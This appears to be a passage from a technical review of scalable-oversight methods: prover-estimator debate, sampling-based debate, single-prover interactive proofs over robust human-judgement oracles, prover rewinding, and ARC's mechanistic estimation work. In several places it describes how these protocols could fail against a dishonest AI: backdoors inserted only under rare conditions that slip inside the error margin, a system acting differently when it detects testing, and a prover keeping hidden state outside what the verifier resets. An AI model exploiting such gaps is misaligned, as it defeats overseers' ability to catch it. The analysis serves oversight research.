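A full argument with d rounds of splitting has q^d steps at the bottom. Bob's limit contains 1/η², and since η must be smaller than the honest reward, this factor grows like ρ^(2d). Ignoring other factors, prover-estimator debate requires less computation than the full argument only if ρ² is smaller than q. Repeated halving fails this condition because ρ² is 4 and q is 2, so prover-estimator debate compares worse with the full argument as transcripts get longer.

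The drug studies satisfy it, because 16 is less than 90. But with 90 subclaims the factor 2^(3q) is about 10⁸¹, so the protocol would be useful only for extremely long arguments. The protocol does better with smaller votes. When seven subclaims are all true and the majority decides, ρ is 7/4 and ρ² is about 3.1. With the same n and the same margin of 10%, Bob's limit falls below the length of the full argument at 45 rounds, where the full argument has about 10³⁸ steps.

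Brown-Cohen and colleagues also compare the protocols by the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal. If Bob picks subclaims at random, he finds a single flaw about once in q^d debates, whereas their protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates. By that count, ρ only has to be smaller than q. The count leaves out Bob's own computation. It may also be optimistic, because rewards can be close to 1 in some debates and close to −1 in others, and measuring a difference of 1/ρ^d between average rewards can then take about ρ^(2d) debates. In that case, ρ² again has to be smaller than q.

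The formula is only an upper limit, so a much smaller Bob might be enough. Results in cryptography suggest that some of its factors could shrink and others might not. Cryptographers also build simulators whose output a limited observer can't distinguish from the real output. In *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015), a simulator for ℓ bits of leaked information needs about 2^(5ℓ)/ε² times the observer's size, where ε is the permitted error. An earlier construction in the same comparison has a factor of only 2^ℓ/ε², plus a separate term of 2^ℓ/ε⁴. So the factor 2^(3q) may be due to the method used in the debate proof.

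The factor 1/ε² is harder to remove. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) reports an earlier result that any simulator which uses the tests only as black boxes must call them on the order of 1/ε² times. Bob uses Alice only as a black box, so if the result carries over to debate, a Bob built by this method can't avoid the growth with ρ^(2d).

### Bob moves second

The theorem shows that for every Alice there is a Bob who can handle her, though different Alices may require different Bobs. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then chooses the best reply. If Bob had to commit first, Alice could look for the kinds of subclaim on which his probabilities were wrong and build her arguments from them.

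A second theorem covers the case where both sides play this game almost perfectly. Suppose that honest Alice lacks a stable argument on at most a fraction ε of the questions, that she can't answer her own subclaims on at most another ε, and that neither side could gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by playing better. Then Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly, which is less than 5% if ε = 0.01. But with that ε, ρ = 2 and 10 rounds, the permitted gain is only about 0.000005, on a scale where a single reward can be close to 1.

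For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. They suggest taking Bob's estimates from a language model's next-word probabilities, or from how often the model gives each answer when asked repeatedly.

Christiano's overseer A[C], which may use the computation C as a hint, has the same order of play. Bob is built for one particular Alice and keeps calling her. The guarantees are related as well. Let Φ be a property of the two sets of beliefs, as in Christiano's dominance condition, and take as a test "score the answer if Φ holds, and zero otherwise". Indistinguishability then implies that

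P(Φ) × |average truth given Φ − Bob's average estimate given Φ| < δ.

This is the dominance condition with a margin of error, restricted to properties that a small program with access to Alice can compute and to the subclaims that come up in the debate. In the earlier example of 80 code changes where dominance failed, the overseer's estimates for ten of them were too low by 0.3 on average. Those ten are an eighth of the changes, so the left side is about 0.3/8, or 0.04, and Bob would have to correct the error for any δ smaller than that.

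The margin weakens the guarantee for rare cases. In the numerical example above, δ is η/21, or about 0.000002. If the same pattern appeared on fewer than about one question in 130,000, a difference of 0.3 would fall within the margin and Bob's probabilities could stay wrong. An Alice who inserts backdoors only under very unusual conditions might face no penalty. Dominance has no such exception, and it also covers beliefs that never come up in a debate.

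Dwork and Tankala show that a simulator can pass tests much larger than itself if the function to be imitated is fixed before the simulator's size. For any such function, there is a size s and a simulator of size s that passes tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰, with an error of at most 1/10. A classic theorem gives a simulator about 1/ε² times as large as the tests it has to pass, and several arguments seemed to prove that the simulator must always be larger than the tests. The counterexamples in those arguments choose the function after fixing the simulator's size, so they don't contradict the new result.

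So a party with the smaller budget can sometimes produce probabilities that a party with a much larger one can't tell from the truth. The result has no direct use in debate, because for questions of n bits it guarantees only that s lies between n and n to the power 10³⁰⁰. Dwork and Tankala also hold the questions fixed, whereas in debate Alice chooses the subclaims, so a different Alice gives Bob different questions to estimate.

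### Criticism and open problems

Beth Barnes, who led the experiments in which people ran into obfuscated arguments, called the work impressive in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title somewhat misleading. In her view, the difficulty had always been completeness, and the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post.

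Barnes read the first version's stability condition as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition admits those arguments, but their ρ can be large. A step that needs both of its parts has a ρ of 2, and one that needs all 90 of its parts has a ρ of 90. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could present mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

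It is unclear how many of the claims that matter have stable arguments. According to the 2025 post, a claim has one if enough independent pieces of evidence support it. The idea comes from John von Neumann, who proposed taking the majority output of several copies of an unreliable machine part. The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent. Three benchmarks run on the same misconfigured machine, for example, are not independent evidence. Barnes also mentions systems that learn to translate a language without parallel texts. Such a system might translate a sentence correctly without having a compact argument for its translation.

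Honest Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims in her own argument. Irving explained in the comments that the theorem needs this condition because, without it, one could restate almost any problem in an algebraic form with plenty of independent evidence, none of which the debaters could evaluate.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that, as in the original debate proposal, the two must have similar abilities and Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or her context. In the theorem, Bob gets this knowledge because he can call Alice at any gate. A real Bob would need comparable access, and Alice would have to answer his calls as she would in the debate.

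Jacob Pfau, another commenter, wondered whether Barnes's doubts came from the proof showing only that a small Bob exists. He also proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments are available. Two debaters can see a textbook proof that the judge can't, and they argue about whether the book uses a given theorem to prove another. The dishonest debater can offer a valid proof that the book doesn't use, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural.

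Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains debaters with this protocol. Irving said in the same discussion that most oversight experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that their guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. They describe mistakes in human judgement and information hidden in the choice of subclaims as unsolved problems.

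### Replacing Bob's estimates with sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by four of the revision's authors, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim and states an answer to every subclaim. Bob then calculates the ρ of that split. If ρ exceeds a preset limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights described above, and the debate continues with it. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

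Suppose Alice claims that 60 of 90 studies support the drug, but the drug doesn't work. At least 15 of the 60 claims must be false, so a random choice among them picks a false one with probability at least 1/4. After ten such rounds, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. Repeating the debate 4.8 million times exposes a lie with probability 99%. The full argument would have 90¹⁰ steps, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

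Bob only has to work out which sets of errors would change the conclusion, and he can do this without knowing anything about the studies. It is easy for a vote but could take a long time for a complicated rule with many subclaims. The extra computation therefore goes into repeated debates instead of a larger opponent.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate the probability of each subclaim | Sample a subclaim by its weight |
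| Limit on Bob's size | q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², with calls to Alice | The work of finding the weights in each round |
| Number of debates | On the order of ρ^d | On the order of ρ^d log n |
| Guarantee | On average over questions | For every question |
| Order of play | Bob adapts to Alice | Neither side has to adapt |

Li and colleagues criticise the older protocol for the last two of these differences. Bob's winning strategy in that protocol depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way, whereas in their protocol each side's best strategy is the honest one, whatever the other does. They therefore expect training to be more stable, but they report no experiments. Their protocol also requires Alice to keep every split within the limit on ρ, so an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument loses immediately.

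The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose Bob is honest, the judge has the entire argument, every branch ends in a different human judgement, and ρ is at least 4 in every split. To reach the right verdict at least 90% of the time, whether or not the human judgements support Alice's conclusion, the judge and Bob together need at least 0.8 × 4¹⁰ human judgements for ten rounds, or about 840,000. Giving Bob more computing power doesn't reduce this number, because he can learn how people would judge a step only by asking them.

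Li and colleagues see room for improvement because their lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, as do all the earlier theorems on debate. A protocol might do better if Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or if human answers had a known structure that allowed one answer to be checked against others.

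## One prover instead of two: proofs that need robust questions

Every debate protocol so far relies on an honest opponent. Interactive proofs, which are older, do without one. A single prover answers a verifier's questions, and soundness must hold against any prover. Adi Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a polynomial-time verifier who can use randomness can check every problem in PSPACE this way, if the prover has unlimited computing power. Debate reaches the same class. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) adapts interactive proofs to neural networks.

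Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed doubly-efficient interactive proofs for people who pay someone else to run a computation. The verifier's time grows roughly with the length of the input plus the depth of the computation (the longest chain of steps that must run in order). Such proofs would make a second debater unnecessary, but they stop working when some steps are human judgements.

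### Where the classical proofs break

Suppose two switches, a and b, each equal 1 when on and 0 when off. Alice claims that "a or b" is true for all four settings, but it is true for only three. The verifier replaces the condition with the formula a + b − ab, which equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

1. Alice has to give a formula for the total over both values of b, for any a. The correct one is a + 1, whose values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 3. To support her claim of 4, she gives 2a + 1 instead.
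2. The verifier picks a random a from 0 to 100, say 37. The correct total is 38, but Alice's formula gives 75. The two formulas agree only at a = 0, so she had a 1 in 101 chance of getting away with it.
3. Alice now has to defend the total of 75 with a formula in b. The verifier picks a random b, say 52, and works out 37 + 52 − 37 × 52, which leaves 84. Alice's formula will almost certainly give something else.

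A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ settings, but the protocol needs only a hundred such rounds.

In the last step, the verifier evaluates the condition at a = 37 and b = 52. Although a switch can only be 0 or 1, the verifier can do this because it has the formula. Now suppose a and b are the binary digits of a clause number, and the condition is that a lawyer would object to that clause. The lawyer can judge clauses 00, 01, 10 and 11, but no clause has a = 37. Only Alice could supply the missing value, and she is the one the verifier is checking.

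A result relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate relativises because the judge can settle a disputed step by asking a person one ordinary question, but IP = PSPACE does not. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) see this difference as the reason for adding a second debater. They also cite a claim by the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

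### Why one prover can't handle every question

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle gives an independent random reply to each possible question. For any time limit t, there is a computation of about t steps that no verifier can check if its number of oracle questions grows more slowly than t. This is true even if the verifier may do a great deal of other work, and even if the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

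A contract that passes only if all 5,000 clauses are safe illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose one clause, in a random position, is unsafe. Alice runs the honest prover's program but tells it that this clause is safe too. A verifier that asks a lawyer about 100 clauses has only a 2% chance of asking about the unsafe one. If it doesn't ask about that clause, it sees exactly what it would see with a safe contract, which it has to accept. So when the answer depends on every reply, the verifier has to check nearly all of them.

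Barbara and colleagues also prove that when the claim is that a solution exists, the prover's messages must be about as long as the description of the solution, even if the verifier is allowed many more questions than the computation uses. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, illustrate this kind of problem with a search for a molecule that passes every laboratory test.

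A random oracle is an extreme case, because its reply to one question reveals nothing about any other. Human judgements have patterns, so a lawyer who accepts one clause will probably accept another that differs only in a date. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-prover protocol when the oracle is a person, but such a protocol has to rely on some special feature of the oracle or the computation.

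Chiesa and colleagues propose having the oracle attach a digital signature to each reply. The verifier can then check by computer that a reply is genuine, without asking the question again. This works for every computation, given a trustworthy signer and a standard cryptographic assumption. However, Alice needs a signature for every reply she uses, so a lawyer would have to judge all 5,000 clauses. Signatures suit a database or a laboratory better than human review, where the aim is to avoid collecting most of the judgements.

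### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues instead require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's replies. If a changed reply leads to different later questions, the oracle answers those questions correctly, and only the deliberate changes count towards ε.

Robustness makes spot checks useful. If a computation is 1% robust and Alice claims the wrong output, more than 1% of the replies behind her claim must be false. The chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of checks needed is the same whether there are 10,000 replies or 10 billion. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols uses 2/ε checks, which is 200 here, so the chance of a miss is at most about 13%. Repeating the protocol reduces that chance.

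Robustness resembles the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, since both rule out conclusions that depend on a few replies. In the earlier drug example, with 60 of 90 studies in favour, the majority verdict stays the same even if about 15% of the replies are wrong. But Chen and colleagues require robustness for every input, so majority voting would not meet the definition if another drug had nearly equal numbers of studies for and against it.

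They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse isn't worth much. They also suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. But repeating questions doesn't help against a prover who chooses where to lie. If eleven lawyers judge each of the 5,000 clauses, Alice can hide an unsafe clause by changing six of the 55,000 replies. That is about 0.01% of the replies, compared with 0.02% before. The verifier would need about 27,500 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding a false reply, far more than the 5,000 judgements needed to review the whole contract once.

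A single prover can convince a verifier that few of a contract's clauses are unsafe, but not that all of them are safe if the verifier makes only a few checks. Chen and colleagues open with the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, and that task isn't robust as they state it. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and how to formalise adding redundancy.

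### How the proof works

Spot checks alone aren't enough, because Alice could invent replies after learning which ones the verifier will check, or give true replies to questions that the instructions never ask. In the simplest protocol, the input determines all the questions in advance:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and obtains a record of every question and its reply.
2. She and the verifier run a "proof of proximity" for the claim that this record leads to "yes". In such a proof, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record, but will almost certainly reject if the record differs from every acceptable one in more than a set fraction of places. The verifier ends by naming about 1/ε entries that it wants to see.
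3. Alice supplies those entries, and the verifier checks each reply by putting the question to the oracle.
4. Alice uses a classical doubly-efficient proof to show that the instructions really do ask those questions. This works because no oracle is needed to determine them.

Suppose the right output is "no". If Alice supplies a false entry, step 3 or step 4 will almost certainly expose it. If all her entries are true, the verifier has in effect tested the true record. Because the computation is robust, the true record differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every record that leads to "yes", so the proof of proximity fails.

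The instructions may also include questions that depend on earlier replies. A code reviewer might ask whether a change deletes stored data and, only if it does, whether there is a backup. Step 4 then involves human judgement, so the classical proof no longer works. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels and work backwards from the last. For each level after the first, Alice gives another proof of proximity to show that the questions follow from the earlier records. The first level's questions depend only on the input, so a classical proof is enough for them.

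This recursion has a weakness, because a proof of proximity only guarantees that some record close to the true one would lead to the later questions. There may be many such records, and Alice could pick whichever suits the entries that the verifier requests. So she must first send a checksum of each level's record, a shorter string that no two records close to the true one can share. For example, if at most one entry can differ from the true record, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum after multiplying each entry by its position. Two different records that are each within one change of the truth can't agree on both numbers. If up to r entries can differ, 2r such numbers are enough.

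### What the verifier pays

Chen and colleagues give four protocols. In the table, ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the computation, D its depth, d the number of levels and n the length of the input. The entries omit constants, logarithmic factors and the length of a question, and they hold for a fixed chance of error.

| Computation | Guarantee holds against | Verifier's time | Verifier's questions to the oracle |
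|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Robust, d levels of questions | Any prover | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
| Robust, d levels of questions | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | n | 1 |

In the first two rows, the verifier can save computing time by using more human judgements. Suppose a computation asks a million questions, all fixed in advance, has a depth of 100 and is 1% robust. If the input is short, the verifier needs on the order of 100 judgements and a million steps. But a computation that tolerates 1% false replies also tolerates 0.01%, and if the verifier uses that smaller figure, it needs about 10,000 judgements and 20,000 steps.

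The honest prover needs polynomial time in all four protocols, though Chen and colleagues don't specify the polynomial's degree. The verifier has a much smaller budget than the prover, whereas Christiano wants the overseer to have the larger one. The verifier also learns only whether one output is right.

### Guarantees that limit the prover's budget

In the first two rows of the table, Alice may have any amount of computing power. The results in the last two rows depend on cryptographic assumptions about what she can't compute.

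In the cryptographic protocol for robust computations, Alice uses a hash tree to compress her whole record into one short string. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. Alice hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string is left, which she sends to the verifier. She then proves that she knows a record that matches this string and leads to "yes", and she reveals the entries that the verifier picks at random. With a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to show that an entry belongs to the record.

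To change an entry afterwards, Alice would have to find two pieces of data with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, blind search would take about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, attempts, which is about 10¹⁶ years for a machine that makes 10¹⁵ attempts a second. Doubling the length of the hash squares the number of attempts, while the verifier's work grows only modestly. A verifier with a small computing budget can therefore resist a prover with a vastly larger one, provided that no method is much faster than blind search.

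Nobody has proved that such methods don't exist. The guarantee therefore assumes a limit on what the overseen system can compute, and a developer has to set that limit before knowing what the system can do. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, argue that AI progress makes such assumptions less safe. They cite recent results that were discovered by AI and are still under review. If correct, these results refute a well-known conjecture about how hard some problems in NP are, and lead to a faster attack on a problem that underlies some widely used encryption. Chen and colleagues' protocols use different assumptions, but they too depend on a system not finding a shortcut that human mathematicians have missed.

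### Oracles with a low degree

In the last row of the table, a polynomial of low degree must produce all the oracle's replies, but the computation doesn't have to be robust. The verifier must be able to ask for the polynomial's value at any point, including points like a = 37 that match no ordinary question. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points, so a false record is wrong almost everywhere and a single random check will nearly always expose it.

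Alice builds one polynomial, G, that gives the i-th question at point i, and another, F, that gives the replies. She commits to both and proves that the computation outputs "yes" with these questions and replies. The verifier then picks a random point u and uses its one oracle query to check that F(u) is the oracle's reply to G(u). If the computation has a billion steps, the oracle's degree is 1,000 and there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false F passes this check with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

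Chen and colleagues point out that a standard method turns any database into such a polynomial. But somebody trustworthy still has to compute the polynomial's value at u, which generally depends on every entry in the database. Human judgement doesn't come with a polynomial. Chen and colleagues describe this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but they don't have a protocol for those yet.

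### Resetting the prover

Guan and colleagues replace cryptography with the verifier's control over the machine that runs the prover. The verifier saves Alice's state just after she computes her record, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. Her reply to one request can't depend on the others, because she has no memory of them. This resembles cross-examination in debate, where a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent.

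The resulting protocol works even if Alice has unlimited computing power, as long as the computation is robust for the input in question. The verifier first has to read the whole description of the computation, but can reuse this work for every later input. After that, its running time depends only on ε and the lengths of the input and output. The honest prover's running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee fails if Alice can store anything outside the saved state, such as a note in a file that the verifier doesn't reset.

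Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that made up to 67 million calls to a classifier of handwritten digits. The verifier typically needed about 76 calls, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Verifying became faster than running the computation directly once the computation made about seven million calls, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. These computations must have been extremely robust, because 76 random checks are that reliable only if about 30% of the replies behind any false result are wrong. A computation that was only 1% robust would need about 2,800 checks.

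### What a defender of debate can answer

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable AI models with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They consider this last requirement the most doubtful, because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

The objection about equal abilities is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater that can carry out the task and predict human judgements can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. A defender can also reply that debate doesn't assume the debaters are inherently honest. Training rewards each side for exposing the other's errors, and the theorems show that honesty can win. But they don't guarantee that training will produce an honest debater. If both models ignore the same unsafe clause, the judge will never hear about it, whereas the soundness of a single-prover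 proof doesn't depend on anyone's incentives.

Debate's main advantage is that an honest opponent can point to the one unsafe clause in 5,000. It also needs only a constant number of human judgements when people's answers are fixed, while a single-prover proof needs at least about 1/ε. Hammond and Adam-Day cite 2024 experiments in which debate worked better than "consultancy", where one AI model argues for an answer, but was only a limited improvement over the judge working alone. This is weak evidence against single-prover proofs, because a consultant only has to persuade the judge and doesn't follow a protocol that would expose false replies.

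The choice between one prover and two therefore depends partly on the question. When a conclusion rests on thousands of roughly equal pieces of evidence, one prover can be enough, and obfuscated arguments are no threat because nobody has to find one particular flaw. To catch a backdoor in four lines of code, however, the verifier needs an honest opponent or has to check nearly everything.

Like debate, single-prover proofs need a description of the computation that defines the right answer. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could let a verifier check a task that people don't know how to do.

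## Judging a computation from its code instead of running it

An overseer who has a system's code can judge the system without a prover or an opponent. The overseer can simulate the system by running it on sample inputs and counting how often something goes wrong, or read the code and work out how often to expect that.

Suppose a program tosses 30 fair coins and deletes a database if the results match a fixed pattern of heads and tails. The probability of deletion is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. An overseer would need to run the program about a billion times to see a single deletion, but could calculate the probability from the code by multiplying thirty factors of 1/2.

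That calculation is right only if the tosses are independent. If the program tosses one coin, copies the result 30 times and looks for 30 heads, the probability is 1/2. An overseer who reads code therefore has to find which parts depend on each other. For example, a circuit might output 1 when two conditions hold: x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. If each bit is independently 1 half the time, each condition holds with probability 1/4, and multiplying them gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both conditions use x₂.

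### Estimates that start from independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed a general method for such calculations. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It treats two quantities as independent unless an argument shows a link between them. Its estimate for the small circuit would start at 1/16 and rise to 1/8 once it was given an argument about the shared bit.

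The paper's main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates are always too low for circuits that reuse a bit, it should already have raised them.

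The Alignment Research Center, where this work began, now calls such methods "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Its 2025 research agenda, *Competing with sampling*, gives an extreme example. A program reads n bits, and a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation has to count only the hundred tested inputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 100/2ⁿ.

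This rule looks perverse if the program always outputs 1, although the center expects that a short explanation would then exist and correct the estimate. The rule makes more sense for an AI system that can tell when someone is testing it, because good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### The matching sampling principle

The center aims for mechanistic estimates to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computation. If an overseer runs a program on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs.

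The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator can always do as well. For every type of program M, there should be an estimator G such that every setting θ of the program's parameters has an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ. For every ε, G should then meet three conditions:

1. Its running time is at most a constant times 1/ε² runs of the program.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, with both averaged over a random part of the input, c.
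3. It is mechanistic.

The explanation has to work for many values of c, because otherwise it could state the answer. It is a kind of advice, and may be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people. The principle therefore avoids a difficulty in the log-determinant example, where an overseer had to put a strange calculation into human terms. But the overseer gains much less than Christiano's target requires. With 1/ε² times the budget of one run, it learns an average, and may still not know other things the system knows.

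*Competing with sampling* supports the principle with a program that reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, where a rough calculation gives 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because several parts of the program reuse the same bits, the explanation can list those bits. Alternatively, the output may depend on only the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains that percentage, but once the estimator can ignore the other 90 bits, it can try every combination of the first ten.

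With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would do little better than sampling, which is why the center aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes for much larger gains on programs with more structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs.

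### Which computations researchers have tried

Most of the results are for random problems, which need no explanation because they have no hidden structure.

| Computation | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that a random point meets many random linear conditions | Method competitive with sampling |
| Share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula | Method competitive with sampling |
| Permanent (a sum of products of entries) of a random matrix of 1s and −1s | Method competitive with sampling |
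| Average output of a wide network with random weights | Proof and experiments |
| Average output of a two-layer network with a trained second layer | Partial progress in 2025 |
| Average output of a random recurrent network, which reuses its weights at every step | Open |
| Average output of a fully trained deep network | Open |

The most detailed evidence comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network in which each neuron adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The paper's estimator takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs.

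In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its values over all inputs roughly follow a bell curve. If the curve has mean 0 and variance 1, the average after replacing negative values with 0 is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An integral gives this number without running the network. The algorithm does such calculations for every neuron, layer by layer, while tracking statistics called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve.

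Tracking cumulants up to a higher order, K, gives the overseer more accuracy but takes more computation. The table compares the fastest version of the algorithm to sampling for a network of width n (n neurons per layer), ignoring constants and the effect of depth.

| K | Squared error | Algorithm's time | Sampling time for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
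| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

Wu and colleagues prove that time n/ε² is enough to reach a squared error of ε², whereas sampling takes n²/ε². The proof applies when ε² is at most about 1/n², the number of layers is fixed, and each neuron's function is a polynomial.

In experiments with networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to lose to sampling at K = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like the number of layers to the power K, so going from four layers to eight at K = 4 would multiply it by 16. According to their operation counts, the algorithm would also take about 3.6 times as long, and a run of the network about 1.8 times as long. The advantage over sampling would therefore shrink about thirtyfold, which is enough to eliminate most or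 all of it.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, which the researchers attribute to inefficient code. It also does badly on narrow networks, where a higher K can even make the estimate worse.

The result on rare events is more promising for oversight. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step so that it outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. That many runs would miss a one-in-a-million event more than 99% of the time. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000, and the algorithm beat every other method they tried for events as rare as roughly 1 in 50 million. For rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

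In 2026, the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to improve these estimates. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows". For networks with 16 layers of width 1,024, one entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines 75% of an estimate calculated from the network's weights with 25% of one from sampling. The entry reports that this combination is more accurate than either estimate alone. An overseer may therefore do best by both reading the code and running it.

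Trained networks are much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the algorithm would have no way to tell which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that an explanation could identify these cumulants and be updated at each training step. So far this is only a plan. In the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers concedes that the center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

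### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal version of this idea, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. Let P(C) be the property that whenever an input to the circuit C ends in n zeros, the output does not. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

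- for every C with property P, there is a π of polynomial length for which V accepts; and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

The property is very rare in random circuits. For n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a one in a million chance (1/2²⁰) of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. A typical circuit therefore has about a million such inputs, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 10 to the power 455,000. But a circuit that flips every bit, for example, does have the property, because inputs that end in zeros give outputs that end in ones, and a short π can state this.

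The center chose this property because running a circuit doesn't settle whether the circuit has it. An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check a few random inputs and ignore the advice. For a typical reversible circuit with n = 100, finding one input that violates the property would take about 10³⁰ runs. A working verifier would use the code and the advice to decide in polynomial time.

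If the verifier also had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every claim that no counterexample exists would then have a short proof, which most theorists doubt. The actual conjecture is much weaker because the verifier may accept some false claims.

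Among circuits that leave their first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest at random, about 37% have property P, and nothing obvious distinguishes them from the rest. The verifier must accept the 37%, and the center expects it to accept others of this kind too. Acceptance therefore means that the property is plausible given the circuit's structure, which is weaker than a proof. The limit on false acceptances also covers only random circuits, so a developer who trains a system, or an adversary who designs one, might produce a circuit that the verifier wrongly accepts.

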